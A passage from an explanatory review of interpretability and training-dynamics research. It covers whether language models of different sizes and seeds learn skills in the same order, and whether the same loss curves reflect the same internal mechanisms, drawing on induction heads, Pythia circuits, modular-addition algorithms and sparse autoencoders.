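The large model first trained for three rounds on equal amounts of data for each skill. Choi and colleagues then compared its progress with the small model's to find the matching stage, and followed the small model's path from there without further adjustment. Over eight runs, this needed an average of 30.9 per cent fewer tokens than using equal amounts throughout (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 50.9 per cent). Running the program directly on the large model saved 34.4 per cent, so the small model's path worked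 nearly as well.

The interval is wide because there were few runs. The experiments were also short. The eight runs with equal amounts of data used about 825,000 tokens in total, while Pythia's original training used about 300 billion.

In a related test, the researchers examined whether the order of the mixtures mattered, using multiple-choice questions from five academic fields. They chose one path from the 70-million-parameter model before any of the large runs, then applied it to eight runs of the 12-billion-parameter model without the three trial rounds.

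| Training data | Runs that reached every target | Total training rounds saved |
|---|---|---|
| Path in the original order | 8 of 8 | 60.3% |
| Average mixture of the path throughout | 8 of 8 | 10.3% |
| Path in reverse | 8 of 8 | 6.0% |
| Path in random order | 6 of 8 | Not calculated |

Reversing the path removed most of the benefit, even though the model received the same mixtures. With two other paths from the small model, every large run also reached its targets when the path kept its original order. Some runs on altered versions of those paths never reached their targets, so the researchers could not compare average savings in the same way. On the story questions, the original path saved 35.1 per cent of tokens, while two of eight runs on the reversed path missed the targets.

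Choi and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Liu and colleagues, who observed the order in which models learn during ordinary training. The replay experiments test an explicit curriculum and show that a sequence of data chosen for a small model can speed up a large model's training. The large model might still learn the skills in a different order if trained on an even mixture.

The benefit may come from wasting less data on skills that have already reached their targets. Savings were smaller when more of the data went to those skills, and larger when more went to the skill furthest from its target. A path from the small model would help in this way if both models were slow to improve at the same skills.

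Some direct evidence suggests that small and large models learn skills in a similar order. At matching stages of training, the two skills furthest from their targets in the small model overlapped by 93 per cent with those in the large one, compared with 40 per cent for two skills picked at random from five. The overlap was just as high when the two models' runs used different seeds. But a program was steering the training of both models at the time, which could have made them more alike. A test without this steering would train small and large models on equal amounts of every skill and compare when each skill reached its target.

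## Word statistics and theory as explanations of a common order

Models trained from different seeds learn tokens and skills in broadly similar orders. Models of different sizes seem to as well, though this is less certain. The training text may determine this order, because some of its patterns are simpler or more common than others. Researchers have examined this explanation by comparing models' predictions with simple word counts. They have also derived mathematically the order expected from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to lower the loss.

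### From single words to longer sequences

The simplest word statistic is unigram probability, which is how common a word is overall. A bigram probability also depends on the previous word, and longer n-grams, such as 5-grams, depend on more of the preceding words. After "the United", a unigram model still gives "the" a higher probability than "States", while a trigram model gives "States" a much higher probability.

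Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared language models with these statistics throughout training, using 1,418 checkpoints from about 80 runs. Most of the runs were of Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and up to ten seeds per size. Eight were of GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The researchers trained the other 18 models themselves, also on OpenWebText, with six seeds for each of three designs: the Pythia transformer, Mamba, and RWKV, a recurrent network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it.

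At each checkpoint, they recorded the log-probability the model gave to each of 77,999 words from sentences outside the training data. They correlated these values with log-probabilities from n-gram counts. In every design, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by those with longer n-grams in order of length. Chang and colleagues had found a similar sequence in five seeds of one transformer.

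Part of this sequence is unsurprising, because longer n-grams usually predict text better than shorter ones. A model that begins with word frequencies and improves gradually will probably resemble each n-gram model in turn. But the result rules out some other orders, such as memorising many long phrases before learning which words are common.

The order of the stages was more consistent than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally reached each stage earlier than smaller ones, but larger GPT-2 models reached each stage later. Larger models also moved further from the short n-grams by the end of training.

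### What the high correlations mean

In the 18 runs that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves, the log-probabilities from different runs had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards, whether the runs differed in seed or in design.

Shared batches may explain some of this agreement, because the three designs read the same sequences at the same steps when they had the same seed. They can't explain all of it, since runs with different seeds read the data in different orders and still agreed. The runs lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1 per cent of Pythia's training, so they provide little evidence about whether the three designs still agree later in training.

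The correlation also covers only the word that actually came next. Fehlauer and colleagues pointed out that word frequency alone can make such correlations almost perfect. Suppose a few simple statistics explain 95 per cent of the variance in each model's log-probabilities, in the same way for both models. The two models would then correlate at 0.95 even if they had nothing else in common. If the statistics explained only 70 per cent of the variance and the models correlated at 0.93, the partial correlation after controlling for those statistics would be about 0.77. High agreement is therefore more informative later in training, when simple statistics explain less.

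### Separating the predictors

Michaelov and colleagues also measured semantic similarity, which is how close a word's meaning is to that of the words before it. "Pilot" is close in meaning to a sentence about an airport, for example. They calculated similarity from published word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meanings. Like the n-gram probabilities, it correlates with word frequency. One version correlated with unigram log-probability at 0.67 to 0.69, and another at about 0.35. A model that used only word frequency would therefore also seem sensitive to meaning.

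Their second experiment dealt with this overlap by using three predictors together in a regression:

log p(model) = c + β₁ × log p(unigram) + β₂ × log p(5-gram) + β₃ × similarity

All the variables are on the same scale, so each β is the change in the model's log-probability, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay fixed. The unigram β shows whether a model favours common words more than the 5-gram counts would justify.

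Every model went through the same three phases. First, the unigram coefficient rose steeply while the 5-gram coefficient fell slightly below zero. Then the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose sharply. Finally, both changed more slowly and began to settle. From early in training, similarity had an effect that word frequency and 5-grams did not explain. Word frequency also had an effect that the other two did not explain, even late in training.

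The three predictors together explained the most variance early in training, when each model relied most on word frequency and could do little more than predict common words. At that point they explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The share then fell sharply, to as low as about 50 per cent in the largest models.

The regression only partly separates the predictors. If a five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, the 5-gram estimate is replaced by the estimate for the last four words, multiplied by 0.4, and so on down to single words. The "5-gram" predictor is therefore sometimes based on a bigram or unigram count. A regression can also show only that a model's predictions resemble those of an n-gram, not that the model calculates anything like one.

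The claim that the phases are consistent across training data rests on two collections of mostly English text. When the researchers swapped the n-gram counts from one collection for those from the other, the results hardly changed. This suggests that the two collections have similar word statistics, so comparing models trained on them is a weak test of the claim. Training on data with very different statistics, such as computer code or another language, would be a stronger test.

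### Testing models on artificial text

An earlier study, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024), used a more controlled test. It generated artificial text that had the same n-gram frequencies as Pythia's training data but was otherwise as random as possible. The unigram version drew each token independently according to its overall frequency, and the bigram version drew each token based only on the one before. A model can predict such text well only by using those frequencies, because the text contains no grammar or facts beyond them.

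Belrose and colleagues generated artificial text from unigram or bigram statistics and measured the loss of Pythia models on it throughout training. The loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had started to rely on longer patterns that the artificial text lacked, before falling again. They attribute this second fall to in-context learning, since a model that has read enough of a random sequence can infer its statistics. In support of this, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss began to fall over the length of each sequence at about the same point in training.

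The pattern was broadly similar at all sizes, although the smaller models' loss rose again late in training. The curves differed very little between seeds. The researchers trained two small models with a much longer warm-up of 14,300 steps and found no consistent change in the curves' overall shape. This suggests that the learning-rate schedule is unlikely to cause the sequence, which correlations from ordinary training runs could not have shown.

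Belrose and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect models to learn simple statistics first. They write the average loss as a sum of terms, in which the first involves averages of single inputs, the second pairs, the third triples, and so on. The formula divides the nth term by n! (1, 2, 6, 24, ...), so the terms for complex combinations should start out small. They also prove that for text, these statistics correspond to n-gram frequencies. They present the argument about learning order as intuition, not as a proof.

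### The quantization model

Word counts describe what models predict early on, but a general theory of learning order also has to cover facts and skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. It also proposes that models first learn the skills that are useful most often.

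The model assumes that the frequencies of the skills follow a power law. If k is a skill's rank, from most to least common, the share of tokens that depend on it is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all skills, which makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill. Learning that skill lowers the loss on the token from b to a. After a model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

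L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose skill the model has not yet learned. For large n, we can replace the sum of k^(−(α+1)) with an integral from n to infinity, which equals n^(−α)/α. This gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α)

The excess loss is therefore proportional to n^(−α). If α is 1, the frequencies of the skills are in the ratio 1 to 1/4 to 1/9 and so on. After the model has learned ten skills, 5.8 per cent of tokens still depend on skills it has not learned. After 100 skills, 0.6 per cent do, so learning ten times as many skills reduces the excess loss to about a tenth.

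To connect skills with model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of weights. A model with N weights can then learn a number of skills proportional to N, and its excess loss is proportional to N^(−α). For training time, they suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a skill may be proportional to 1/p_k. If so, the excess loss after S steps is proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)). This is one possible origin of the power laws that Qiu and colleagues used to explain loss collapse.

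### What the model predicts about order

According to the quantization model, small and large models learn the same skills in the same order, but large models learn more of them. Similarly, Xia and colleagues found that the tokens a large model had stopped improving on were roughly a superset of those a small model had stopped improving on.

The equations do not include the seed, so taken literally they predict the same order for every seed. But the model also implies that many skills are almost equally common. With α at 0.083, a value that Michaud and colleagues estimated from Pythia, the most common skill is 2.1 times as frequent as the next, but the 100th most common is only 1.1 per cent more frequent than the 101st. If chance shifts learning times by even a few per cent, runs with different seeds will often learn those two in different orders. They should still learn the 100th before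 the 1,000th, because the 100th is 12 times as frequent.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each required the network to compute whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks were equally complicated, but their frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. The average loss fell smoothly, even though the loss on each subtask fell suddenly. Results varied more noisily across network sizes than across amounts of data, and the researchers suggest that the starting weights may have influenced which subtasks a network learned.

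For language models, the evidence is indirect. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which weights mattered to each prediction. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. If the groups are skills, the way Pythia's loss depends on model size implies that group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

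The two numbers agree within that uncertainty, but the test is weak. Learning ten times as many skills reduces the excess loss by 17 per cent if the exponent is −1.08, but by 42 per cent if it is −1.24. The groups also came from a single finished model, so they don't show the order in which it learned anything.

Michaud and colleagues also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so either predicting each of these tokens depends on several skills or learning may be gradual after all. They had only one run per size, so they could not tell whether the sudden drops they did see were noise. They add that some skills may depend on others, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order.

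### Revisions to the model

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size on loss well but usually underestimates the effect of training steps. When the exponent for size, α, is 0.083, the model predicts a slightly lower exponent for steps, 0.077. The paper proposes an alternative called the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal. They would be equal if the number of skills learned grew in proportion to the number of steps, whereas in the quantization model each new skill takes longer to learn than the last. Equal exponents fit published results somewhat better, though the paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes how loss falls.

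In both versions, loss still depends on how often a model needs each skill. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Billa's small transformers learned equally common tasks in a broadly consistent order.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to include complexity by treating learning as finding the shortest description of the data. The description's length is the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule fails to predict. If a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example, the simple rule gives the shorter description below 10,000 examples and the complex rule does above that. In a partly artificial test, the features that neural networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the order this theory predicts. However, the theory concerns how much data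 is available, so it applies only indirectly to the order of learning within one run.

### Why strong patterns come first

The quantization model assumes that training picks up common skills first. In a much simpler kind of network, gradient descent can produce such an order without that assumption. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. These networks can learn only linear relationships, but their weights change in a nonlinear way during training, which makes them useful for studying the order of learning.

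The relationship between inputs and outputs in the training data can be split into separate patterns, each with a strength s. A pattern is strong if it links inputs to outputs consistently and in many examples. Let u be how much of a pattern a two-layer network has learned, so that u starts near 0 and ends at s. For suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, u changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

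where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Progress is slow at first because u is the product of a weight in each layer, and each weight grows in proportion to the other. When both are tiny, neither grows much. Then u rises rapidly and levels off as it approaches s, so the learning curve is S-shaped.

Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned half of the pattern:

t = (τ/2s) × ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

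Here u₀ is the starting value of u. Because s is in the denominator, a stronger pattern takes less time to learn. The table gives the times for several patterns, in units of τ.

| Strength of pattern | Starting value u₀ | Time to learn half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.90 |
| 5.0 | 0.001 | 0.85 |
| 4.8 | 0.001 | 0.88 |
| 4.8 | 0.002 | 0.81 |

If both patterns have a starting value of 0.001, the network learns the pattern of strength 10 about four times as fast as the one of strength 2. This ratio rises to 4.5 if both start at one millionth, and approaches 5, the ratio of the strengths, as the starting values shrink further.

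Saxe and colleagues found that these equations also approximated linear networks with small random starting weights well. A network with a nonlinear step learned the same task in a similar way, but they caution that this similarity probably depends on the task.

### When seeds should change the order

By the same equation, the pattern of strength 2 would need a starting value about 270 times as large to be learned before the pattern of strength 10. Ordinary random starting weights are unlikely to favour a weak pattern by that much, so a model should learn the strong pattern first whatever its seed.

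For patterns of strength 5.0 and 4.8, however, a small difference in the starting value of u is enough to reverse the order. If both start at 0.001, the network learns the stronger one first, at time 0.85 compared with 0.88. If the weaker one starts at 0.002 instead, the network learns it first, at 0.81. Since u is a product of two weights, each weight needs to be only 41 per cent larger to double it. The order should therefore vary between seeds for patterns of nearly equal strength, but not for patterns whose strengths are far apart.

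*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this theory to other network designs. In this account, learning slows near saddles, which are points where the loss is almost level but can still fall in some directions. At each saddle, a network behaves like one with fewer units. It then starts using one or more new units, and the loss drops until the network reaches the next saddle.

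In linear networks, the data determine the order in which the network learns patterns. It learns them in steps if their strengths are well separated and together if their strengths are equal. The number of hidden units makes little difference as long as there are enough, which gives some theoretical support for a common order across sizes.

In simplified attention, by contrast, the starting weights determine which head develops first. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity v that grows at a rate of v². If one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the first grows without limit as time approaches 100, while the second only doubles to 0.01. A small early advantage therefore lets one head take over a function while the others remain almost unused. This kind of network learns in steps even when all the pattern strengths are equal. The data then don't favor any pattern, so the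 starting weights must determine the order.

The theory applies only in some cases. The steps become less distinct as the starting weights get larger, and Zhang and colleagues expect some nonlinear networks not to follow the sequence of saddles. Their analysis of how weights change covers only two-layer networks, although they saw similar steps in simulations of deeper ones. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result about the first step in deep nonlinear networks with small starting weights. In the best direction for leaving the starting point, one pattern dominates the weights of the deeper layers. But nobody has shown that a full-sized language model, with many layers and a more complicated training method, follows these equations.

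Some results from small transformers fit the prediction about near-ties. Billa's models always learned to reverse digits well before they learned addition, but they learned addition and remainders at more similar times, and the order of those two varied between runs. So few tasks cannot establish the pattern. Researchers could test it properly by using the measured learning times of tokens in one set of runs to estimate the average gap between each pair, then checking how often each pair changes order in runs with other seeds. The theory predicts frequent changes when the gap is small and almost none when it is large. If widely separated tokens often changed order, something other than near-ties would have to explain why seeds disagree.

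### A common order without a common mechanism

None of these explanations requires models to work alike internally. Very different networks can learn in a similar order if the training text makes some patterns more common or easier to learn and gradient descent picks up the strongest patterns first.

Michaelov and colleagues, for example, trained transformers, RWKV models and Mamba models. RWKV and Mamba lack the kind of attention heads that transformers use, yet all three designs moved from word frequency to longer sequences. Their early predictions were also close to those of a program that only counts words. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause of these phases.

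Two linear networks can learn the same patterns at exactly the same times even though no unit in one does the same job as a unit in the other. Suppose network A has two hidden units and uses one for each of two patterns. We can make network B by rotating A's hidden layer by 45 degrees at the start of training, so that each unit carries a mixture of both patterns, and adjusting the output weights to compensate. The two networks then give the same outputs, and under ordinary gradient descent on the same data they continue to do so at every later step, with the same loss curve and learning times.

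Whether A and B have the same mechanism depends on how "same mechanism" is defined, but it is harder to argue that a transformer and a recurrent network do. In both cases, the order of learning would be the same whether or not the mechanism is, so the order can't settle the question.

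## Whether the same curve means the same internal mechanism

To find out whether two models work alike, researchers have to identify the parts that produce a behaviour and test the effect of interfering with them. The best-known such part is the induction head, because the loss curve visibly changes when these heads form.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

An induction head lets a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later reaches "Ada" again. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "Quill":

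1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer stores information about the preceding token. The position of "Quill" now holds a record that "Ada" came before it.
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer looks for a position with a matching record, and finds "Quill".
3. The later head copies "Quill" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the model doesn't need to have seen the name in training. The mechanism normally takes two layers, because the induction head depends on the earlier head's output.

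Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or somewhat earlier in the small models, this gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer. Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss curve also had a small bump, where the loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

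Predictions of individual tokens changed as we would expect if induction heads were responsible. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The shared timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The larger models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, with a gap from about 2.1 billion tokens to at least 4.3 billion, so large differences in timing could have gone unnoticed. Each model was trained only once, and models that shared a dataset were trained on it in the same order. Particular batches are an unlikely cause of the shared timing, though, because a second set of small models trained only on books changed in a similar way. But something else that develops at the same point, such as a general ability to combine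 layers, could produce both the induction heads and the other improvements.

### Which evidence is causal

Olsson and colleagues tested the connection by changing the network design. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing the current position with a "key" at each one. The researchers let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, so a single layer could form induction heads, which normally require two layers. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the ability to form induction heads affects when the bump appears.

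The researchers also tested trained models by removing heads. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The results were less conclusive in small models that also had feed-forward layers, and the researchers did not run these tests on the full-scale models. Their case that induction heads also account for most in-context learning in large models therefore rests mainly on similar curves and a few examples.

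GPT-2 shows why it is risky to infer the same mechanism from the same curve. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that it can also perform induction through another mechanism. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current word, such as "Ada", and copies its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. Both mechanisms satisfy their definition of an induction head, which depends only on where a head attends and what it copies.

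The mechanism can also change within a single run as the loss falls. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers to 99.99 per cent accuracy on an artificial task. Blocking the direct connection from first-layer heads to the output then lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although those heads had helped lower the loss through that connection earlier in training.

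### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models throughout training. One of their four tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, they replaced the signals outside it with signals from a sentence in which Mary gave the drink. If the model still preferred "Mary", the circuit was enough to do the task. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance.

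Models of most sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and the attention heads that support each ability appeared at about the same time as the ability itself. Induction heads usually formed soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Larger models did not always learn faster. On the names task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned at a rate closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model.

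The Pythia models' shared data order could explain some of this agreement. So could their shared learning-rate schedule, because its warm-up ends at about 3 billion tokens, around when many of these heads form. Their shared context length, the amount of text a model can read at once, might also matter. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified task, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. That result doesn't transfer directly to ordinary training. Pythia's context length is a quarter of that used by Olsson and colleagues, so the quadratic relationship would imply a sixteenfold difference in timing, but the actual timings are much closer.

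More importantly, the heads that perform a function can change after a circuit forms. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Another head specialised in continuing sequences, such as "12" after "11". It lost this function late in training, just as a head in a later layer took it over, and the model's performance hardly changed.

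To see whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues divided the names task into three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer the name movers away from "John".
3. The name movers copy "Mary", while a further group of heads lowers the probability of the repeated name.

For each step, the researchers measured the effect of disrupting the relevant attention heads, then divided it by the effect of disrupting every head that could have influenced that step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the resulting scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. The scores stayed fairly stable even as individual heads changed roles.

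This is some of the best evidence that models of different sizes use the same mechanism, because it comes from interventions in language models trained on ordinary text. But the researchers worked out the steps from the finished 160-million-parameter model, then checked how much other checkpoints and sizes relied on them. A model that scores 50 per cent could also be using another route that they did not look for. They also found some differences. For example, the circuit in the larger models included a type of head that detects repeated tokens, but the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model did not. The heads that lower the probability of repeated names helped performance in Pythia but hurt it in the original analysis of this task, which used GPT-2.

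Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm on only one task, in one model family, with one run per size. They caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

### Blocking a mechanism during training

Removing a part from a finished model can show that the model uses it, but not that the model needed it in order to learn. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) therefore intervened during the training of BERT, in which some attention heads come to connect grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun.

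This attention pattern appeared abruptly at about the same time in three runs with different seeds. The loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and grammar scores on BLiMP rose sharply soon after the pattern appeared. The timing suggests that the pattern leads to grammatical ability. However, runs with a stronger pattern did not have better language abilities, so the observational evidence was conflicting.

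Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (highest attention weight between two related words)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words. Training penalises the pattern when λ is positive and rewards it when λ is negative. When training penalised the pattern throughout, neither the pattern nor the jump in grammar scores appeared, and the models finished with a higher loss. When training rewarded it, the loss fell sooner but ended higher than normal. These results are averages over three seeds.

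This is stronger evidence than matching times, but the penalty discourages every head from attending strongly between related words, so it may also cut off information that other mechanisms need. The experiment shows that these models need attention between related words to learn grammar normally, but it is less clear that they need specialised heads for this.

The penalised models' loss also dropped suddenly, at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to a different strategy that normally competes with the grammatical one. Two models' loss curves can therefore both drop suddenly even though the models are learning different things. Penalising the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps produced models that did better than normally trained ones at step 100,000, though the advantage faded with longer training.

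### Equal accuracy from different algorithms

Small networks that learn modular addition provide the clearest counterexamples. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Networks can learn this almost perfectly, so differences in accuracy don't complicate the comparison.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks usually represented the numbers as points around a circle but combined them in different ways. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two numbers' angles. In the Pizza algorithm, it averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of their midpoint. Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score:

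Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers being added, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers, which is 30 degrees on a clock face. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so the algorithm cannot determine the answer.

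| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 + 11 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The networks overcame this weakness by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

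When the researchers isolated each of the main circles in a network without adjustable attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in outputs, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock. When the researchers limited each network to a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b, while the Clock network's did not depend on the difference.

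Those two networks differed in design, so comparing them does not show that the seed alone can change the algorithm. But Zhong and colleagues also report that small changes to the settings or starting weights can change which algorithm a network learns, and that some networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once.

Networks that use the same general method can still use different frequencies. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), four networks trained on addition modulo 113 from different random seeds all reached a test loss below 0.0000004. Each represented the numbers as points on circles, with three or four main frequencies that determine how the numbers are arranged. The first network used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and the fourth used 11, 12 and 18. Only one frequency appeared in more than one network.

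*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these solutions are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. Unlike 12, which is 3 times 4, a prime number such as 59 or 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so the networks use approximate groupings instead. Each grouping narrows down the possible answers, and several together identify the correct one.

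Both views can be correct because they describe the networks at different levels. The abstract algorithm is a useful common description for explaining why so many networks solve the task with only a few frequencies. But limiting a network to one circle makes some sums fail in a Pizza network and not in a Clock network, and we need the more detailed description to predict the effects of such changes.

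### Matching neurons and features between seeds

Another approach looks for corresponding parts in different models without first working out an algorithm. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons, the individual units of a network, in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. They correlated the responses of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models.

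The universal neurons usually had a clear function. Some turned off attention heads, some made the model's predictions more or less certain, and others raised or lowered the probability of a particular group of tokens.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through training in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80 per cent remained universal at later checkpoints. Disabling them significantly increased the loss and changed the models' predictions. To show that they matter more than other neurons, researchers would need to compare this effect with that of disabling an equal number of non-universal neurons.

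Models trained from different seeds may divide the same information differently among their neurons, as the rotated linear network did, so the low percentage does not mean that 95 per cent or more of their computation differs.

Researchers often address this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons and may correspond better between models.

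But the features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, varying only the autoencoder's seed. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. They found similar variation across three language models and two data sets.

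The features also varied less in autoencoders that used a penalty to keep most features inactive than in those that kept only a fixed number of the most active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

If two autoencoders trained on the same language model share only 30 per cent of their features, finding 30 per cent overlap between autoencoders trained on two different models would not show that the models differ. Before comparing language models, researchers need to measure the overlap between several autoencoders trained on each one.

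### Similar representations with different uses

Some measures avoid matching individual parts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) records how similar a model's internal activity is for each pair of inputs. It compares this pattern of similarities with the pattern in another model and gives a score from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activity does not change the score, so the rotated networks in the earlier example would score 1.

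A high CKA score may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a score of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their design and the shared inputs. Without this baseline, a score of 0.612 might look like evidence that training had made the models alike.

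*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) also used CKA, to measure when a model's internal activity settles. It compared Pythia checkpoints with the final checkpoint of the same model. By 20 per cent of training, the feed-forward layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model averaged a CKA score of 0.8, while those of the 70-million- and 160-million-parameter models scored around 0.5. Larger models therefore approached their final state sooner, even though Tigges and colleagues found that several abilities appeared after similar numbers of tokens across model sizes. Because each model was compared only with itself, the result does not show whether small and large models ended up with similar activity.

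*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific example of similarity that can mislead. It examines how language models represent the numbers 0 to 999 in their embeddings, the lists of values that stand for tokens at the model's input. Parts of the embeddings repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A Fourier transform, which measures the strength of repeating patterns, shows these as spikes. Every language model in the study had these spikes, including transformers, recurrent networks and older systems that only learn word vectors. The spikes also appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

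The spikes do not show that a model can use the pattern. Suppose we represent each number with a single value:

value = last digit + B × (number without its last digit)

If B is 0.001, every number ending in 3 has a value between 3 and 3.1, so the last digit is easy to read. If B is 1, numbers ending in 3 have values from 3 to 102, which overlap with the values of numbers with other endings. The repeating pattern is equally strong in both cases, because B changes only the spread among numbers with the same last digit.

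Fu and colleagues tested for usable information by training a simple classifier to predict each number's remainder from its embedding. For division by 10, the classifier's kappa was 0.85 for a transformer, 0.78 for Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design) and near zero for an LSTM (an older recurrent design). The LSTM's result was near zero even though all three models had trained on the same text and its spike was larger than the transformer's. Adding connections that let information skip layers helped the LSTM learn a usable pattern.

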